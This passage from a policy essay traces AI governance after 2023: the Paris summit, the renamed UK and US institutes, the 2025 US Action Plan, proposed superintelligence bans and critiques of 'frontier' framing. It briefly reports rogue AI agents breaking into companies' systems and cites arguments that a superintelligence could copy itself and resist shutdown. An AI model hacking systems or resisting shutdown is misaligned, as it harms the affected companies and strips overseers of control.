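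American pressure only partly explains why the statement left out existential risk. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, *The Times* reported that the United States had insisted on a statement with no reference to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The text sent to delegations does refer to the environment and the United Nations, so the organisers were willing to ignore Washington on those subjects. They probably left out existential risk at least partly because they did not want to mention it either.

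The United States refused to sign the declaration. JD Vance, the vice president, told the meeting, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", according to The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. Britain also refused, but gave almost the opposite reason. Twycross (2025), a minister, wrote to another member of the House of Lords that the declaration did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, however, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said it was difficult to tell what in the text the British government disagreed with.

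The Paris summit showed that the frontier vocabulary had never become common ground among all the governments that signed at Bletchley. Its host had other priorities and dropped nearly all of that vocabulary within fifteen months of Bletchley. In response, Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed a separate process limited to safety and security. Vance objected to burdensome rules across the economy, and testing a few advanced models would conflict much less with his position.

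### New names in London and Washington

Three days after the Paris summit closed, Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announced at a security conference in Munich that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would study how people could use AI to make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse.

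Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. The press release gives only examples of misuse, but in *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament ten days later, Kyle (2025) cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" and said that Britain must not ignore them. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, Kyle also said elsewhere that losing control of AGI would be catastrophic and that people must avoid it "at all costs".

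The new name made the institute easier to explain to a security audience without removing the older worry from its work. The best evidence is that in November 2026 its directors wrote to the prime minister mainly about self-improvement and the difficulty of controlling AI. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) raised a different concern, that the partnership with the defence laboratory would shift the institute towards the military's own use of frontier AI, which also carries security risks.

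In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. The centre would still test models by agreement with their developers, but would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also resist what the administration considered unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology. *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvao, 2025) describes the change as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness.

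Lutnick's department applied the word "demonstrable" to biological risks, although most of the concern was still about what future models might do. It seems to have used the word to separate dangers that security officials recognised from those they regarded as speculative, rather than to set a standard of proof.

### The American action plan

The Action Plan of July 2025 put the new centre in charge of testing frontier models for national security risks. The White House warned that the most powerful systems might soon help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It wanted agencies to recruit leading AI researchers and keep their tests up to date. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* notes that this matches a provision in the National Security Memorandum on AI, which Biden signed in October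 2024. The policy therefore continued after he left office.

The White House argued for testing on the grounds that American models were ahead, so their dangers were "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries would soon have. This reason suited an administration intent on winning a race. On this view, testing an American model is partly a way of gathering intelligence about future Chinese ones, which a government can want even if it doesn't want to restrain its own companies.

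The plan's firmest demand on biology applies to laboratories and their suppliers rather than AI companies. Institutions with federal research funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and the White House wanted this enforced "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The plan proposed testing in partnership with AI developers. Imposing a duty on laboratories and their suppliers was apparently easier than imposing one on the companies whose models had prompted the concern.

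| Concern | Paris statement, February 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, February 2025 | US AI Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Not mentioned | A main subject | Tests of frontier models, screening of DNA orders |
| Cyberattacks | Not mentioned | A main subject | Tests of frontier models |
| Loss of control | Not mentioned | Risk from "the models themselves" | Research on controlling AI |
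| Bias and inequality | Inclusion and gender equality | Left to other parts of government | Diversity, equity and inclusion to be cut from federal risk guidance |
| False information | "Information integrity" | Freedom of speech outside its remit | Misinformation to be cut from the same guidance |

The American entry on loss of control comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, which says the plan calls for major investment in the control and robustness of AI systems and in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. As in the American plan of 2016, this support is for research. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* cautions that the plan consists of proposals, limited to the tools that federal agencies already have. That caution applies to everything in the right-hand column.

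### Who accepted what, and for how long

Guest was confident only that the word "frontier" would appeal to Democrats, but Trump's officials kept it in the plan's headings, including "Ensure that Frontier AI Protects Free Speech and American Values". "Safety", by contrast, lost favour in both London and Washington. MacCarthy thought the word had always suggested AI that escapes human control and threatens humanity, and had given many people the wrong idea of what the institutes did.

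Cyber risk has been the most durable concern. It survived a change of party in both countries, and in June 2026 Trump made it the basis of his order on frontier models. Biological risk also survived both changes, but it is not a criterion in the 2026 order for choosing which models to examine. Security officials, politicians from both main parties, and companies willing to cooperate with tests all accepted these two concerns. Agreement was weaker among governments that cared more about jobs, investment or access to AI, as the Paris text shows.

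The US federal government accepted that frontier models were dangerous but did not impose binding rules on them. The 2026 order gives it no authority to approve or block a model's release (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The White House finished its framework for voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities in early August, weeks after rogue AI agents had broken into companies' systems (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). It had still not published the framework in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Binding rules on frontier models came from the European Union and from American states such as California.

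Loss of control had less support among governments. British ministers of both parties took it seriously, while the Trump administration supported research on it but left it out of the new centre's list of "demonstrable" risks. A leader could raise extinction in a speech in 2023, but governments left it out of the Bletchley and Paris declarations. Britain still kept a team working on loss of control, under a name that no longer mentioned safety, and the team could advise the prime minister when AI self-improvement became a practical question in 2026.

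## What the frontier vocabulary left out

The concerns that suited security agencies were only part of what worried people about AI in 2023. At Asilomar, researchers had set conditions for building superintelligence and opposed an arms race in autonomous weapons. Others worried about harm that ordinary AI systems were already doing, for example through biased hiring software or police surveillance. Critics have since accused governments of neglecting both sets of concerns. These critics disagree among themselves, since many who stress present harm consider superintelligence a fantasy.

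### Asilomar principles in the texts of 2023

Principle 23 of the Asilomar AI Principles (2017) accepts the development of superintelligence only for the good of all humanity, rather than of one company or country. The UK government set no such condition at Bletchley. In its summaries of the summit's roundtables, it wrote that new frontier models "must be developed and tested rigorously" (UK government, 2023), which is advice on how to build them. At Seoul in 2024, companies promised not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks tolerable. But a system could pass every safety test and still be one that most people did not want, and neither the summaries nor the Seoul commitments gave the public a say in whether to build it.

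The category of frontier AI makes it hard to discuss superintelligence separately. The British definition covers any general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the best ones of the day, so it does not distinguish between a superintelligent system and a model slightly better than GPT-4. It is also a poor basis for a ban. If a government withdrew the most capable models, the next most capable would become the frontier, and it would have to withdraw those too.

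The frontier vocabulary obscures the choice of whether to build a superintelligence, and some people who doubt that AI will cause extinction rely on that choice. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with an all-powerful doomsday computer is straightforward: "don't build one". In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) treat this as part of a wider argument that people will have several chances to intervene before a superintelligence can harm them. They doubt that the later chances, such as switching the machine off, would work against a system far more intelligent than people. Not building the machine avoids that problem, but it requires someone to decide against building it.

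Governments had a reasonable answer to this in 2023. Twenty-eight countries could hardly have agreed on a ban when many experts thought superintelligence unrealistic, and step-by-step testing might stop a dangerous system without anyone having to define superintelligence. But this answer covers only safety, not who would benefit from a system that proved safe or who should decide.

Principle 19, on avoiding strong assumptions about the limits of future AI, did survive. The British government wrote in the chair's statement that participants found the potential for leaps in capability "particularly pressing", alongside misuse and loss of control. The concern had narrowed because officials were thinking about the next few generations of models rather than how far AI could eventually go.

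The idea of common benefit also remained, but as a general aim. According to the UK government, countries agreed to work inclusively towards "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible AI". One of the summit's five objectives was to show how safe development would let people use AI for good around the world. The document that set those objectives does not cover who should own the most powerful systems, or what should happen if one company or state gets far ahead.

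The summit had no counterpart to Principle 18, which opposes an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. The British government wanted to combat misuse by "non-state actors", which excludes armies. The governments of the United States and China attended, and they probably found it easier to agree about such actors than about their own armed forces.

Leaving out military AI can be defended on the grounds that other bodies were dealing with it. States had been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. On 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, a committee of the UN General Assembly approved its first resolution on them. Biden's order of the same week left military uses to a separate memorandum. But separating the subjects was a weakness, because an arms race gives governments a reason to rush the development of the same general models they were promising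 to test carefully.

### The return of superintelligence

The question of whether to build superintelligence returned most visibly in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do so safely and keep control, and until the public strongly supports its development. The introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and lists concerns from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to extinction.

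The signatories included Prince Harry, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. By July 2026 there were 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The range of signatories shows that the demand crossed party lines, but the number of signatures doesn't show how many people in general support it.

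The statement of May 2023 only warned of a danger, but the new statement also called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that developers can control it and the public consents to it. Scientists could in principle settle the question of control, but no experiment could show that people ought to want a superintelligent system. Principle 23 had judged superintelligence by its purpose, and the new statement added the requirement of consent. It does not specify how anyone would measure either condition. Since leading researchers disagree fundamentally about the danger, requiring scientific consensus could keep the prohibition in force for a very long time.

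Three weeks earlier, on 29 September, US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced a bill that referred to superintelligence, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would require anyone who developed a system with more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody could release such a system without complying, and violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day, but the bill would not ban superintelligence.

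The bill uses the two vocabularies for different purposes. It determines who has a duty by a compute threshold taken from the frontier laws, and it makes superintelligence a subject for officials to investigate. They would have to assess whether the systems they tested could reach superintelligence or threaten humanity's existence. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, they would also have to propose ways for the government to prevent or manage it, which could include nationalisation. No company's duty depends on whether its model is superintelligent, so the bill avoids the problem of regulating a system that nobody can identify in advance.

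The senators also included present harms in the same text. Their definition of an "adverse AI incident" includes loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". The drafting is loose, and a strict reader might take the word "and" to require damage to all three. The definition of loss of control covers any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, so a chatbot that wrote 200 words when its operator had asked for 100 would technically qualify.

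On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a plan to ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. They unveiled the bill on 23 September. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders's Senate office, it would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and the United States would seek a worldwide ban.

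| Text | What counts as superintelligence | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | AI that can work alone for long periods, match or exceed people in most domains, and potentially modify itself in ways that could escape control | Officials study the prospect and propose options |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | A prohibition that scientific consensus and public support could end |
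| Sanders-Casar bill, September 2026 | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | A permanent ban |

The harshest measure uses one of the broadest definitions. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the AI to be banned as a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", but the summary from Sanders's office uses the phrase "match or exceed". AI that only matches people is AGI, not superintelligence. A prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale in late 2026 match people across a broad range of tasks, so a court would have to decide how broad the range must be.

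The sponsors drew on the newer vocabulary to make the ban workable. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify their own functions. The sponsors treated these abilities as warning signs of superintelligence, though the first two closely resemble examples that officials used in Biden's 2023 order to identify dangerous frontier models. Such abilities are easier to test for than superintelligence, but a ban on any model that can deceive people might cover most capable models.

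The sponsors also used the companies' own safety policies to argue for the ban. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, they cite promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their models outgrew their safeguards, and accuse the companies of doing nothing meaningful to back up those promises. Sanders also said that a few "Big Tech oligarchs" should not determine humanity's future, a point close to principle 23.

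Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but the Associated Press gave it little chance in a Republican Congress. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously and called for "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged that others, including people in the technology industry, opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. They have a point, since a ban in one country might mainly change where the work takes place. This objection is weaker against an international ban, which the bill would also have the government pursue.

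In Britain, the former defence secretary Des Browne made a similar proposal in 2026. His RUSI article, *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, calls on the government to prohibit superintelligence in the UK and then build a coalition of states to prohibit it everywhere. Browne argues that a superintelligent system could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down, whereas a nuclear weapon is an instrument that can do none of these things. He praises the AI Security Institute but points out that it tests models only by agreement with companies, so it could not stop anyone from building such a system.

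People who revived the term "superintelligence" did not always use it, as researchers had, to describe a danger to everyone. In the week that Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would call AI "superintelligence", because "artificial" makes it "sound fake". He also treated it as the prize in a national race, saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Principle 23 had rejected developing superintelligence for the benefit of one country.

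### What the Bletchley summit set aside

In its introduction to the Bletchley summit, the UK government defined AI safety broadly, as preventing and mitigating physical, psychological or economic harms from AI to individuals or nations. Under this definition, a biased hiring program is a safety problem. But the government limited the summit to misuse and loss of control because it considered these risks the most likely to arise at the frontier.

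The UK government, which hosted the 2023 AI Safety Summit, named misinformation, bias and discrimination, and mass automation as wider risks that it did not want to minimise. It thought these could be better addressed through domestic policy and by other bodies, such as the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7. It wanted the summit to complement this work rather than duplicate it. The summit's scope was also limited by its length of two days and its capacity of about 100 participants.

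This is a fair reason for dividing up the work, but it covers only some of the harms that critics had in mind:

| Present harm | Introduction to the summit | Other official texts |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Left to other bodies | Executive Order 14110; EU AI Act |
| Loss of jobs | Left to other bodies, as "mass automation" | Executive Order 14110; Paris statement |
| Surveillance | Not mentioned | EU AI Act, which restricts live facial recognition by police |
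| Concentrated power | Not mentioned | Paris statement, on market concentration |
| Environmental cost | Not mentioned | Paris statement, on energy use |
| Military use | Only misuse by "non-state actors" | UN talks on autonomous weapons |

The government's expectation that others would address discrimination turned out to be largely right. The AI Act became law in 2024 and places binding duties on AI used in hiring, policing and other sensitive areas. In the same year, the Council of Europe opened for signature a treaty on AI and human rights. The expectation was less accurate for military use, which both texts exclude. The government did not claim that anyone else was addressing surveillance, concentrated power or environmental impact.

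The summit was somewhat broader than its published scope. The chair's statement records "substantive discussion" of AI's impact on society, and the government's discussion paper gave societal harms as much space as misuse. But these subjects had little influence on what governments set out to do. Neither of the institutions that Britain and the United States created afterwards had discrimination as its main task, and in 2025 the British institute said that bias was outside its remit.

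### Objections to the word "frontier"

Some critics think the word itself encourages neglect. *The harms of terminology* (Helfrich, 2024) argues that people should reject the term "frontier AI" altogether. Others object to the metaphor's history. In *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (Schneier on Security, 2024), data scientist Nathan Sanders and security expert Bruce Schneier recall that American frontiers meant land grabs and gold rushes as well as exploration. They argue that the idea of open territory has provided "a permission structure for imperialism and exploitation" and could do so again for AI. Jacobin also published the essay, with an introduction complaining that technology companies use the image to declare themselves above the law.

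Guest had expected the word "frontier" to please Democrats because it recalled Kennedy, while Nathan Sanders and Schneier associated it with dispossession. Both associations are real, but it is harder to show that either changed a policy. The EU and California used "frontier" or an equivalent category to impose duties on companies, which they would be unlikely to have done if the word had persuaded them that the law did not apply to frontier AI.

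Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute raised a more practical objection in July 2023. He called "frontier model" an "undefinable moving-target term" that excluded existing models from regulation and attention, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. This was accurate about the industry's first definition and that month's White House commitments. It became less accurate later, because the British definition included the best models of the day and the European threshold covered GPT-4.

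The main defence of frontier rules is that their purpose is limited. In a proposal for regulating frontier AI, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) focuses on new kinds of risk that the most advanced systems may pose. It notes that only five to ten American firms can build such systems, which cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars each. Because experts disagree about what the risks are and when they will arise, it considers reducing that uncertainty perhaps the most important task for now. On this view, a law can cover only frontier models without implying that other problems, such as discrimination, don't exist.

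AlgorithmWatch directs its criticism at the older vocabulary. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, find three faults in arguments about AGI and superintelligence:

- Determinism: people assume that AGI is coming, so they discuss how to align it instead of what kinds of AI society wants.
- False precision: probabilities of extinction are personal judgements collected from experts, but calculations make them look like measured frequencies.
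- An illusion of neutrality: nearly everyone opposes extinction, so a focus on it seems impartial, while it draws attention away from harms whose remedies involve political conflict.

The charge of determinism fits some company leaders, but not the people who want a ban. Like AlgorithmWatch, they deny that superintelligence is inevitable, though neither side often mentions this agreement. The point about false precision is stronger, and it applies to any rule that relies on expected impact, such as principle 21.

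Loi and colleagues go too far when they suggest that concern about extinction depends on counting a nearly infinite number of future people. A 1% chance that AI kills everyone alive today would mean 80 million expected deaths, without counting descendants. Someone can doubt the 1%, but concern about that many deaths does not require an unusual theory of ethics. The frontier laws rely even less on such theories, since California's definition of catastrophe starts at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries.

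They also argue that extinction is a convenient worry for companies, because profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it does not. This may explain why executives found it easy to sign a statement about extinction, but it does not explain why a company would welcome the measures that the worry led to in some places, such as compulsory testing, delayed releases or a ban on pursuing its main goal.

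Leslie, Ashurst and 15 co-authors, several of them from the Alan Turing Institute, are more concerned about power. In 2023 officials described humanity as standing at a crossroads, they write, but the results were mostly voluntary promises, non-binding codes and small institutes. They think discussions of testing crowded out more basic questions, such as who sets the agenda for frontier AI, who controls the means of producing it and who benefits. In an abstract for the *Harvard Data Science Review*, they propose treating AI as a global public utility under democratic control.

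Many people worried about extinction share their complaint about weak results, but the remedy is different. Public ownership could change who profits from a powerful model and who decides how people use it, but it would not necessarily make the model safer, because a public laboratory could lose control of it just as a private one could. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill instead mentions nationalisation as a way to contain superintelligence. A government could take over an AI company for that purpose without giving the public any more say.

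### Whether extreme risks distract from present ones

Many of these critics believe that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI is already causing. A *Nature* editorial in 2023 urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks in reply why people should not care about both, and recommends a joined-up approach to short-term and long-term risks. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the two concerns are logically opposed, but it does not settle whether attention to one reduces attention to the other in practice.

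There is good experimental evidence that talk of existential risk does not distract the general public from AI's immediate harms. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then compared how worried people were about different risks.

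People were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. These experiments averaged 3,600 people each, so unlike the small studies of AI and biology, they were large enough for a finding of no effect to be informative. If participants were split equally among three or four groups, a comparison of two groups would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations.

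The experiments have two limits. Reading a few headlines is not the same as years of news coverage. A person can also take on a new worry without giving up an old one, whereas ministers and legislators have to choose which risks to address. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction between individuals and institutions, concluding that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

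Swoboda and colleagues consider that wider question. They reconstruct the argument as a claim that talk of existential risk has four effects, together with a second premise that these effects distract people from present harm:

| Claimed effect of talk about existential risk | Assessment by Swoboda and colleagues |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation |
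| Technology executives dominate the debate and call for self-regulation | Executives are prominent in many industries because they have money and power |
| Companies direct discussion towards future risks | Little evidence; Google publicly criticised its own image generator for biased and inaccurate pictures |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk and signed others on deepfakes |

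Swoboda and six co-authors also reject the second premise as a general rule, because attention and resources are not always fixed. They allow that some distraction is possible, for example if a developer had to choose between removing biased data and working on long-term control, but conclude that critics overstate it. Their analysis is careful, though one of the co-authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned on existential risk for years.

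Some of the paper's evidence is out of date. The paper dates from January 2025, and that September the same governor signed SB 53, so politicians do now legislate for the dangers of advanced models, though this does not show that they did so at the expense of anything else. A more serious problem is that evidence of steady or growing interest in present harms cannot show how much interest there would have been if nobody had talked about extinction.

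Swoboda and colleagues defend the Bletchley summit by comparing it to a climate conference, which nobody expects to deal with air pollution. The comparison supports holding a specialised meeting. But a two-day agenda has a fixed amount of time, and the hours spent on loss of control could not be spent on surveillance. An institute with a set number of staff has the same problem. Critics are right that, within a single summit or institute, choosing one subject means giving up another.

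Whole governments, however, can address both kinds of harm at once. Biden's order dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as dangerous models, and the European Union regulated both in one act. The sharpest official retreat from work on discrimination came in 2025, under an American administration that wanted to remove references to diversity and misinformation from federal guidance on AI risk. That administration had little interest in extinction, so fear of it cannot have caused the retreat. The Paris statement, by contrast, covered jobs, inclusion and energy but left out catastrophic risk. The record suggests that the attention each kind of harm gets depends more on political priorities than on competition between the two.

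Bareis and colleagues side with the critics. They found that the 81 papers on existential risk in their review rarely considered infrastructure, the power of large technology companies or politics. This is good evidence of a gap in that literature, although papers on other subjects might fill it. They also suggest that Vance's ties to technology investors helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy, which is hard to believe given that he dismissed AI safety in Paris.

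The two agendas can also be connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing AI can make other existential risks worse. Loi and colleagues give an example in which violations of rights weaken democracy, weaker democracies cooperate less, and countries that cannot cooperate fail to deal with a global threat. They complain that people worried about the long term neglect such chains because they are hard to calculate. If the chain is real, even someone who cares only about extinction has a reason to take present harm seriously.

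By 2026, American politicians had begun to combine these concerns. In March of that year, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a halt to building AI data centres. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Sanders's Senate office, described it as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity". According to Gizmodo, the conditions for lifting it included government approval of AI systems before release, protection against higher electricity prices and job losses, and a share of the economic gains for the public. The bill had little prospect of becoming law.

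### Models behind the frontier

A frontier definition also leaves out less capable systems, whatever harm they do. The British government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* excludes powerful but specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and DALL·E 3, which makes images. Even Guest, who found "frontier" useful, wrote in *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* that governance should not focus only on the most advanced models. Gavin Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing California's SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that smaller, specialised models could be at least as disruptive as the large ones it covered.

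Suppose that a company trains a language model with one billion parameters on one trillion tokens to screen job applications. By the usual rule of thumb, this takes

6 × 10⁹ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²¹ operations,

which is about 1,700 times less than the European threshold and 17,000 times less than the Californian one. If employers use it on 10 million applications and it wrongly rejects 1% of them because of the applicant's race or sex, that makes 100,000 cases of discrimination. Nobody dies and no single incident is large, so the harm would not count as catastrophic under SB 53 even if the model were big enough.

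A model can also remain dangerous after it falls behind the frontier. At Bletchley, participants noted that nobody can withdraw an openly available model after its release. Any dangerous ability it has will last as long as someone has a copy, even after officials who follow the frontier have moved on to newer systems.

Supporters of frontier rules can reply that other laws should deal with these cases, and in Europe they do. The AI Act regulates hiring programs based on their use, whatever the size of the model. In the United States, coverage of these cases depends much more on the states, since federal AI policy after 2025 concentrated on frontier models and national security. In December 2025, Gizmodo notes, Trump signed an order to limit state AI regulations that his administration considered too burdensome. Where that effort succeeds, there may be no AI law covering the harms that frontier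 laws leave out.
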